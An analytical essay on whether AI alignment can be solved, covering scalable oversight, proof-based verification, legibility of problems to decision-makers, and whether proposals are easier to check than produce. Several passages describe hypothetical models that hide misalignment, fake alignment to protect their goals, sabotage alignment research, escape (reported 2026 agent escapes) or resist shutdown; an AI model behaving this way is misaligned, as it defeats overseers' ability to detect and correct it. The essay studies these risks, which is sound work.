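Scalable oversight is meant to provide that better way, usually by dividing a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AIs argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one contested step. But some of the easier questions will still call for judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one, and experts may disagree about them. Combining the answers is also hard. Debate suits a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method does this satisfactorily.

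Neither gap proves that the remedy must fail. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected. In the discussion of Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people working with an AI assistant did better than either did alone. Other readers thought this was because the people and the AI had different strengths. On one test, the people had been better at reading comprehension than the AI of 2022. That advantage disappears once the AI is better at everything.

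Bowkis and colleagues propose tests closer to the real problem. In one, non-experts would use an oversight method on questions that normally only experts can judge, and experts would then grade the answers. In another, agents would attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff. Good results would weaken the pessimistic case considerably, although they would still come from problems that some human can judge.

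### Why good behaviour now may say little about the hard cases

Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he is still worried. He expects developers to succeed if they only need to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. On Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, alignment would then be about as hard as building a steam engine. Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that success with current models has done little to rule this out.

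His reason, much like Leike's, is that developers have mostly faced the easy versions of the problems. When models were misaligned, they often wrote down their bad reasoning, behaved badly in obvious ways, and believed invented scenarios. The escapes by OpenAI's agents in 2026 came after he wrote this and were more serious, but people discovered them, so they don't show how developers would cope with well-hidden misalignment.

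Hubinger expects models to get better at hiding misalignment. Early models were bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training favoured simpler characters, including the blackmailing AI familiar from fiction. As models improve, training may favour characters more like a real superintelligence, which would be far harder to catch if they were misaligned. In early 2024, he estimated a 10–15% chance that this kind of problem would be catastrophic.

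He gave a 20–25% chance to a different danger, which he still considers the most worrying. Companies have commercial reasons to train AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and those tasks reward gathering money and influence. Enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to act aligned so that training would not change its goals, so its good behaviour would not distinguish it from an aligned agent.

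By this argument, developers will eventually need "one-shotting alignment", Hubinger's term for a training process they trust in advance because they can't reliably check the resulting model. He thinks the best evidence for such a process would come from trying it on deliberately misaligned models. He also hopes interpretability will help, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at keeping the pretense out of its thoughts. Even then, he says, developers might detect misalignment and be unable to fix it without training the model to evade the detector, though they would at least know the model was misaligned.

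Garriga-Alonso replied that each aligned model can help align the next, which is only slightly smarter and spends most of its training less capable than its supervisor, so developers never have to align a much smarter model in one step. Hubinger called this the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. He put the chance of catastrophe below 50% in each of his own scenarios. But he worried that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself, and that exponential progress would widen the gap between one model and the next.

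The claim about the gap is the weaker of the two. A reader who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that the index was rising roughly linearly. Hubinger cited AI companies' exponential revenue growth in response. Neither the index nor revenue measures how well one model can catch the next one's mistakes, which is what Garriga-Alonso's plan depends on. The only evidence Hubinger could offer on that was that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. Garriga-Alonso agreed that this should lower confidence in his own view.

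## The view that decision-makers will miss problems researchers can see

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree about whether researchers will notice their own mistakes. But executives, rather than researchers, usually decide whether a company releases a model, and governments may allow or forbid the release. Executives and officials may never hear of a problem that some researchers find obvious, or may hear of it and not understand the explanation.

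Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years from outside the AI companies, calls a problem "legible" in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. He argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well deploy one while an illegible problem remains.

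If leaders delay deployment because of legible problems, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. So Dai thinks that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe and may increase it, much as work on AI capabilities does. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. He thinks the best option is to make an illegible problem legible, which is almost as good as solving it because leaders would then wait for a solution.

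A real solution to alignment could also lead decision-makers to go ahead when they should wait. Dai thinks MIRI's public campaigning relies too heavily on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to wait, even though other dangers remained.

### Problems that are hard to see

Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because he expected most readers to dismiss any real one as not a problem. Legible problems were easier to name. For example, most companies wouldn't release a model that said it wanted to cause human extinction or that helped terrorists build bioweapons on request. He thought the most legible problem for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was probably "wokeness", so legibility isn't the same as importance.

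Readers kept asking for examples, and a few days later Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of those he had spent years trying to explain. One is that AI could give people enormous power, over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, which might corrupt their values or reveal that their values were never good. An AI that did exactly what its users intended would not prevent this. Another is that AI might manipulate people, even unintentionally. A third is that AI needs to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on it for safety research. Philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions, and Dai worries that AI could produce new arguments faster than anyone could read them.

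Dai has some evidence that such problems don't reach decision-makers. A philosopher told him that people in the field had little desire for this kind of work and probably wouldn't use it to inform deployment unless its author also made a lot of effort to meet the right people and persuade them. Dai says alignment teams have virtually no professional philosophers to consult, and he compares them to a team building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

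Another possible explanation for the philosopher's impression is that alignment researchers know about these problems but think solving them can wait. One of Dai's readers argued that people could deal with most of them after building an AI that accepts correction. An executive would have trouble telling whether experts neglect a problem because it is unimportant or because it is hard to understand.

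### One visible problem and one hidden one

An invented case shows how much Dai's conclusion depends on what leaders do. Suppose an AI system will be ready to deploy in year 4 and has one visible problem and one hidden one. Researchers will solve the visible problem in year 8 at their normal pace, or in year 4 with extra effort. Each year, other researchers have a 10% chance of solving the hidden problem. Deploying the system always ends in disaster if the hidden problem is unsolved, and does so half the time if only the visible problem is unsolved.

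If leaders wait for the visible problem, extra effort lets them deploy in year 4, when the chance that somebody has solved the hidden problem is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Without the extra effort they deploy in year 8, when that chance is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If leaders deploy in year 4 whatever happens, the extra effort gives them a system with one fewer problem. The chance of a safe outcome in each case is:

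| | Extra effort on the visible problem | No extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for a solution | 34% | 57% |
| Leaders deploy in year 4 regardless | 34% | 17% |

So the same research reduces safety by 23 percentage points with one kind of leader and doubles it with the other. If p is the chance that leaders wait, the two policies are equally good when

0.57p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.34,

which gives a p of about 43%. Above that, the extra effort does more harm than good. These figures leave out any cost of delay, such as a less careful competitor deploying first, and including one would favour the extra effort.

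Making the hidden problem visible also helps only if leaders are willing to wait. If someone explains the problem to such leaders before year 4, they wait for both solutions and the outcome is safe. If leaders would deploy in year 4 regardless, the explanation alone achieves nothing. Dai's warning about legible work and his hopes for making problems legible therefore both assume that leaders will wait for solutions to the problems they can see.

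### Do leaders stop for problems they can see?

Many of Dai's readers doubted the premise, which one called "the halt assumption". That reader pointed out that alignment problems were plainly unsolved in 2025, yet leaders weren't moving to halt AI development. About a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if somebody showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A reply to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* added that many of the companies' leaders had started out very concerned about safety and ended up racing anyway. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the company's new policy.

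The Grok example supports this view less than it seems to, because the Pentagon was a customer rather than the developer, and an offensive chatbot is not a catastrophe. One reader who shared the general worry noted that current releases aren't very dangerous. Leaders might tolerate known flaws now and still stop when the stakes are higher.

Dai answered that his argument still works if it refers only to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that would hold up a release. This restriction keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to very few problems. It also makes the remedy harder, since leaders may understand a newly explained problem and still deploy.

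The case that prompted Dai's post shows the difficulty. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt inexplicably bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out Claude's intended character. A reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because this document was poor. The reader argued that without Carlsmith, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. If the reader is right, Carlsmith's work helps, in the same way that extra effort on a visible problem helps when leaders will deploy regardless.

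Some company decisions could settle the matter. The premise would gain support only if leaders held back a finished system because of a problem they themselves thought could be catastrophic, kept holding it back while competitors caught up, and released it soon after the problem appeared to be solved. The release matters as much as the delay, because Dai's argument requires that solving the problem brings deployment forward. The premise would look false if leaders repeatedly released systems while admitting that such a problem was still open, or ended their pauses on a fixed date or when a rival launched something. Releases with flaws that leaders consider minor are weak evidence either way.

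### Good work and bad reactions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also has doubts about work on legible problems but was suspicious of Dai's reasoning. He said he becomes wary when somebody argues against making a good change because other people will respond to it badly. The standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good", though he didn't fully endorse it. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since their work also does harm only if somebody deploys the result before it is safe. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous.

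Wentworth's suspicion has some merit here. In the hypothetical case, whether the extra effort helps or harms depends on how likely leaders are to wait, which nobody has measured. A researcher who gives up useful work because of a guess about executives could easily make things worse.

His own objection to legible work, which doesn't require any such guess, is that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares RLHF to a software executive judging developers by how many error messages appear on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently, and the executive sees fewer problems although customers are no better off. RLHF can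 hide a model's faults from its raters in the same way.

### Solving visible problems as groundwork

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He says researchers can still study problems that RLHF might hide, by training models without it or with a deliberately weak overseer whose judgements a stronger one checks. This is a reasonable answer for researchers, but it helps less with executives, who mostly see the finished product.

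His main argument is that difficult alignment problems are hard to work on before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. More ambitious methods such as debate use many of the same components, including ways of learning from an overseer whose judgements are expensive. Basic solutions also make later problems easier to explain, because most people won't be persuaded that RLHF would fail to fix a speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. Dai restates the argument as the claim that an illegible problem may have legible ones as prerequisites. He replies by asking whether even less legible problems exist that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

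Groundwork has to come early to be useful. Suppose, in the invented case, that leaders won't deploy until researchers solve the visible problem, and that nobody can start on the hidden problem before then. If researchers solve the visible problem in year 4 or year 8, leaders deploy immediately, leaving no time for the hidden one. If they solve it in year 1, other researchers have three years to work on the hidden problem and a 27% chance of solving it. Christiano's early work on RLHF came well before any system could cause a catastrophe, so the argument is stronger for that work than it would be for work on the last problem delaying a launch.

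The early start may still have done harm by speeding up AI. A reader told Christiano that ChatGPT had advanced AI about as much as a $10 billion investment in capabilities research, mostly thanks to RLHF. He replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference to the model, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realized how good language models already were. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither estimate is based on measurement. Even if the reader is right, RLHF would have sped up AI by making it more useful, not by removing a safety problem that had kept leaders from deploying it.

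### Visible to whom?

Dai treats legibility as all or nothing for simplicity, though he acknowledges that it comes in degrees. This simplification affects his advice that researchers change direction once their work has made an illegible problem legible, since he warns that continuing can be harmful if other illegible problems remain. One reader objected that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Another pointed out that problems are often easiest to solve once researchers can demonstrate them in experiments, which is also when they are most legible. Researchers who followed Dai's advice might therefore leave a problem just as their work on it was becoming productive.

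Legibility also depends on the audience. A reader recalled a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who chooses projects by imagining a company about to deploy a transformative AI and asking what technical research done now would improve its alignment plan. The reader suggested that researchers like Shlegeris may already accept Dai's logic and look for problems that the companies haven't noticed. Dai thinks leaders can mostly see the ordinary technical problems and miss the philosophical ones. Researchers like Shlegeris may think leaders also miss many technical problems, and that many of these will become obvious as AI improves. If hidden problems become obvious before deployment, leaders who stop for visible problems will stop for those as well, and solving the already visible ones early does little harm.

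### Warning leaders about what they can't see

Dai finds it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making every problem on his list legible to the people who matter. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he suggests that future AI advisers might understand the problems better than human leaders do, but they would have to be good at philosophy, which is one of the problems on the list. A discussion with a reader, Will Petillo, led him to another idea. Leaders could accept that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, and that deciding on deployment based only on the visible ones is therefore very risky.

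This warning is much easier to explain than the list, but leaders can't use it to judge when they have waited long enough, because it could be just as true after researchers solve fifty problems as after they solve one. Dai would stop AI development now and resume only when people seem to have found all the most important considerations. Somebody would still have to judge when that had happened, and could miss a problem for the same reasons leaders do now.

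## The views that only proof would settle it, and that nothing could

A mathematical proof would be a clearer signal to go ahead than somebody's judgement that no important problem remains. A proof might take enormous effort to find, but a short program can check it. A proof also covers every case within its assumptions, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Some researchers therefore treat proof as the standard a final solution must meet. Others think no such proof is possible, and that "solved" is the wrong word for work that people will have to keep doing. Neither group would conclude from a run of good test results that alignment had been solved.

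### A theorem that a system is aligned

Leike wants AI to take over alignment research, and in 2022 he asked what it should aim for. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* describes two possibilities. Alignment research could always stay ahead of capabilities, with new techniques ready for each generation of models. Or researchers could find a once-and-for-all solution that works however capable models become. Leike didn't know whether either was possible.

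His sketch of the permanent solution has four parts:

- a formal theory that defines alignment so exactly that a computer can check statements about it, even for tasks the user can't understand
- a process for finding out what people value, which no company controls and which allows for values to change
- training techniques that produce fully aligned systems
- verification tools that can prove the theorem "this system is fully aligned"

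Leike thought the theory and the verification were probably the hardest parts. A theorem about a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take up at least 175 gigabytes, and the model can receive roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. The values might be another neural network, with errors of its own. The best tools of 2022 could prove only that imperceptible changes to a picture don't change a tiny image classifier's output. He suspected a workable proof would look more like interpretability, in which researchers understand every neuron and then use that knowledge to write something much shorter.

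### Proof relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme that doesn't require a complete theory of alignment. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier approves each output before anyone acts on it.

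People who would accept only proof think tests alone can't give assurance that alignment has been solved. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

For example, suppose such a proof covers an AI that controls the valve filling a 100-litre water tank and acts once a minute. The world model is that an open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute and a closed one adds nothing. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The verifier proves that the AI always shuts the valve when the level is 90 litres or more. From below 90 litres, the level can rise to just under 95 before the AI acts again, and from 90 or above it can't rise. A tank that starts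 below 95 litres therefore stays below 95 forever, whatever else happens inside the AI.

No number of test runs could establish that. But if somebody installs a pump that delivers 12 litres a minute, the level can go from 89 to 101 before the controller acts. The proof also doesn't cover a stuck valve or a faulty gauge. And a controller that never opens the valve meets the specification but leaves everyone without water.

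Engineers faced similar limits when they landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, according to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critique of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. So perfect software would only reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

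The critique argues that the worst AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is the weakest, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan that would work, while an AI needs only one, and people may not be able to read the AI's own model.

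A commenter thought the critique's discussion of machines that make DNA was unfair. The critique discusses simulating whole human bodies to prove that a sequence is harmless, but the commenter pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much easier goal. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below some limit, which would require far more biology. Proof is most promising where people can specify exactly what they want to prevent, and "don't cause harm" is too vague for that.

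### How far proof has come

Much of the recent progress has been on exact problems. Dalrymple directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview with ARIA (2025), he described how he and his colleagues abruptly stopped selecting a team for one major part of it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part, which was to develop general-purpose Safeguarded AI, as cancelled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that Dalrymple has become an adviser and that the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity in response to rapid advances in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the new plan, which is for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified products quickly and in large numbers.

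The change of plan doesn't show that the original idea was unworkable. But Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, from January 2026, quotes Dalrymple himself as saying that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling the systems and limiting the damage instead.

AI has meanwhile made it easier to verify ordinary software. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes an AI agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in an arithmetic library and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company is formalizing the language that Nvidia's chips run so that it can prove programs for them correct. These results could make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into computers, but they don't establish what an AI will try to do.

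Guarantees are harder to get for systems that handle ordinary language. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers machine-checked certificates for systems built around language models, including one for how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. That certificate is valid whenever its premise holds. In one study, the premise held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, where a guarantee would be especially useful.

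### The case that there is no finish line

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues that people could not finish alignment even with better tools. He objects to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that AI development stop until the alignment problem is solved, because he thinks it may never be and that waiting for a solution could delay measures people need now.

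Part of his argument is that the target isn't fixed. People disagree about what AI should do, their behaviour only partly shows what they want, and what they want changes, partly because of AI. He imagines a system in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The invention fits everyone's intentions at the time. If transformers later cause severe harm, anyone who judges alignment by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect.

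Leike partly anticipates this in his sketch by asking for a process that adapts as values change. Großmann agrees that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it only moves the difficulty to deciding what is fair. This is a serious problem for a theorem about full alignment, which needs an exact definition, but less serious for a more modest goal, such as an AI that does what its user intends and asks when instructions are unclear.

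Großmann also argues that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is aligned. He cites a study of agents built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, in which groups of agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that no such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The same thing can happen with formal certificates, as *CAGE* (2026) shows for agents that use software tools. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent may spend up to $10. It might misread a price by up to $2, or it might mistakenly use a different account with a $7 limit. If it reads a price as $6, the purchase is safe against either mistake alone, because $8 is within the $10 limit and $6 is within the $7 limit. But if it makes both mistakes, it could spend $8 from an account with a $7 limit, even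 though each certificate was valid. Certifying against both mistakes together prevents this by allowing only prices the agent reads as $5 or less. This is easy with two possible mistakes, but much harder with thousands of agents and the people who react to them.

### Why nobody can build a universal checker

Großmann thinks general guarantees are out of reach even with a fixed target. He relies partly on results collected in Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). One concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction. In the common ReLU type, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. For any given pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function that is easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

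Some methods avoid checking every pattern, but verifying these networks is NP-hard. No method can be both correct and reasonably fast on all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even when each layer has only four units.

No general method can determine whether a Turing-complete system, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, is safe. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is safe, and it were given a program that runs some harmless calculation and then wipes the disk. That program is safe only if the calculation never ends, so the checker could tell whether any calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Agarwal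 notes that deployed language models aren't strictly Turing-complete, because they have limited context and numerical precision. For these models, the practical obstacle is NP-hardness.

Agarwal's other result is that finite observations can't certify behaviour over an unbounded range of inputs. In a small example, a model receives a number between 0 and 1, answers "yes" if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries nothing in that gap can't tell them apart, and any finite set of tests leaves gaps somewhere.

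This is a real limit on testing, but Agarwal goes too far in applying it to every fast verification procedure. Agarwal assumes that the verifier sees only the model's answers, but anyone who can look inside the model can read θ directly. Real networks are much harder to read, but that is a reason to study their internals, and it doesn't rule out proof.

### Why a particular system might still be provable

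The hardness results apply to a checker that must give the right answer for every system. Developers need a proof only for the system they intend to use, and they can design it so that a proof exists. The tank's controller could contain an arbitrarily complicated program, as long as a simple routine always shuts the valve at 90 litres. Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

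A fast checker that never approves a misaligned system will also reject some aligned ones because it can't prove they are aligned. Agarwal tried such a checker on a network with 32 hidden units, and it certified at most 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. Some of the rejections may have been correct, since the network was only about 95% accurate. Still, if a fast checker can certify so little of a network this small, developers who insist on proof may have to give up a great deal of capability.

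Systems that change themselves raise a further problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concedes that people can in principle verify a fixed, finite system. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification. But developers could refuse any modification that doesn't come with a proof that it preserves the property. They would lose some harmless improvements and the system would be less general, a trade-off he says they can't avoid.

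Another possible response is to tolerate a small error rate. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the impossibility results generally hold in this case too. That may be true of worst-case guarantees, but average failure rates are easier to estimate. Three million independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a million, however large the network is. This bound applies to real use only if that use resembles the trials and the model doesn't behave differently when tested. Großmann objects that rare failures add up. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures, and some of those could spread if AI systems can copy themselves.

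### Safe enough for this use, until this date

In practice, both sides recommend similar measures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They would also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trusted backup ready. Großmann wants continuous monitoring and repeated decisions about which uses to restrict. Agarwal would have every safety claim specify the inputs it covers, the remaining chance of error and what the claim does not cover.

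A time limit helps because assumptions go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula, which works for days as well as for any other step. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong on each day, a system that is provably safe in the model will remain safe in reality for n days with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, that is about 97% for 30 days but about 69% for a year. Renewing the approval every month doesn't raise the yearly figure by itself, since twelve months at 97% also come to about 69%. Renewal helps only if somebody checks the assumptions each time, for example by measuring the flow from the tank's new pump, and withdraws approval when they no longer hold.

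For many systems, a limited approval of this kind could replace the claim that alignment is solved. It would also fit Leike's other possibility, in which alignment research stays ahead of each new generation of models. But it works only while people can still withdraw the approval, and a misaligned superintelligence might resist shutdown when its approval expired. Before running a superintelligence even for a day, developers would need good reason to think it would let them stop it, which is a large part of what they wanted from a solution to alignment.

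## Is an alignment proposal easier to check than to produce?

Developers who can't get a proof have to rely on someone's judgement that an alignment proposal is sound. If proposals are much easier to check than to produce, people can judge work they couldn't have done, and AI can do most of the research, as Leike hopes. If checking is about as hard as producing, a correct proposal from an AI is of little use to people who couldn't have found it, and even a person with the right answer would have trouble convincing anyone else.

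People make a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. The weaker version is that judging a typical proposal takes less time and skill than writing it, which could be true even if reviewers were wrong a third of the time. Handing alignment research to AI requires the stronger version, in which reviewers almost never approve an unsound proposal. They can reject many sound ones, because an AI can always write more.

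Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A lenient reviewer who approves 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones passes 8 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so only about 14% of the approved proposals are sound. A strict reviewer who approves 20% of the sound ones and 0.1% of the unsound ones passes 2 sound proposals and about 1 unsound one, so about two-thirds of the approved proposals are sound, but this reviewer also rejects 8 of the 10 sound ones.

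### Problems with quick checks

The idea that checking is easier draws heavily on computer science. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. One such problem is deciding whether some of the 60 numbers on a list add up to exactly 1,000. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, more than a billion billion, but anyone who sees a correct one can confirm it by adding at most 60 numbers.

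The definition of NP guarantees a short, checkable proof only when the answer is yes. If no selection of the numbers adds up to 1,000, there may be no short way to show it. The claim "This plan contains no hidden sabotage" is similar. One act of sabotage would disprove it, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it is true.

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample to the general claim that checking is easier than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Turing showed that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. An article in Scientific American proves this by assuming that such a procedure, H, exists. A program P, N bits long, could then use H to find every halting program of up to 100N bits, run them all, and output a number larger than any they produce.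 But P also halts and is shorter than 100N bits, so it would have to output a number larger than its own output. That is impossible, so H can't exist.

The example compares producing one program with judging every program, but a reviewer rarely has to judge them all. One reply to Wentworth gives the analogy of a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts if it finds one. They can ask for a different program without working out whether this one ever halts.

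Reviewers can also ask for evidence. Confirming that the product of two large primes has exactly two prime factors is hard if you have only the product, but easy if you also have the primes. NP is about checking an answer together with its evidence, which is closer to reviewing alignment research than judging arbitrary programs is.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program with checking proposed ones. They proved that the two problems are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, because anyone with a reliable checker can run it on every statement in the set. Their result concerns what is possible in principle, so it ignores how long the search takes. But it suggests that a fast and reliable checker for alignment proposals would nearly solve the problem of producing one, since an AI could keep generating proposals until one passed.

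### When the author wants to pass

A reviewer who can reject unclear work may still approve flawed work that looks clear. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by Wentworth, distinguishes proposals that leave the reviewer unsure from flawed proposals that the reviewer confidently approves. The commenter expects a good reviewer to approve few flawed proposals and thinks a system that tolerates errors can survive them. That is reasonable for most software but less reassuring for the first system powerful enough to kill everyone.

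Some pessimists argue that a persuasive alignment proposal is unlikely to be correct because incorrect ones vastly outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible ten-page proposals would persuade a given reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A proposal picked at random from the persuasive ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. But the same reasoning would imply that almost all persuasive human research is wrong. It isn't, because people don't pick documents at random, and most are trying to be right. The argument is stronger when applied to an AI that developers have trained to win reviewers' approval, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give for expecting its errors to be hard to spot.

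A second AI could look for the flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. The same may be true of alignment proposals, in which case the demanding claim needs to hold only for people with AI critics to help them. But confirming and fixing one hole after another never shows that none are left. Optimists ask for an example of a flaw that reviewers couldn't confirm even after somebody explained it to them. Pessimists answer that people would seldom notice such flaws, so the lack of examples is weak evidence against them. The pessimists are right about that, but it isn't a reason to think such flaws are common.

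Cryptographers, who routinely deal with deliberate attackers, widely trust the AES cipher without a proof that it is secure. Their trust depends on a great deal of earlier work on which attacks a cipher has to resist. Comparing the effort of designing AES with the effort of reviewing it leaves out the work of learning how to review ciphers. Alignment researchers have done much less of the equivalent work for alignment proposals.

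### Refrigerators and outsourced code

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Christiano comes from their different answers to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks for a "delta", a small difference in belief that accounts for many larger ones. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and therefore that delegation basically works.

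Wentworth disagrees, citing things in his house such as his keyboard, carpet, flip-flops and refrigerator. He thinks that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners were an example.

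Wentworth expects the same when people delegate alignment to AI. He thinks the work will be bad in ways they miss, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for. He is especially alarmed by HCH, a scheme of Christiano's in which a person splits a problem among several AIs, which split their parts further until each piece is easy. Christiano sees this as extending something that works, but Wentworth thinks it repeats the same failure at every level. Wentworth thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is basically right about verification. He doesn't expect people to successfully outsource most alignment work, but he thinks there is a real chance they will.

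The discussion under the post extends the refrigerator example. A shopper wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values, but can't write a formula for that. Even a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best wouldn't settle the question, because the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about their values. Outsourced code has a similar problem. A client who receives a large C program from a contractor wants to know that it does what they want and has no security holes. Formal verification could help in principle, but stating exactly what the code should do may take as much work as writing it.

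Sometimes even the outcome doesn't help. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product works 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. When it fails, the chance that any particular part was faulty is

0.01 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.016.

A worker who thought there was a 1% chance of having made a mistake now thinks it is 1.6%. Somebody would have to take the product apart to learn much more.

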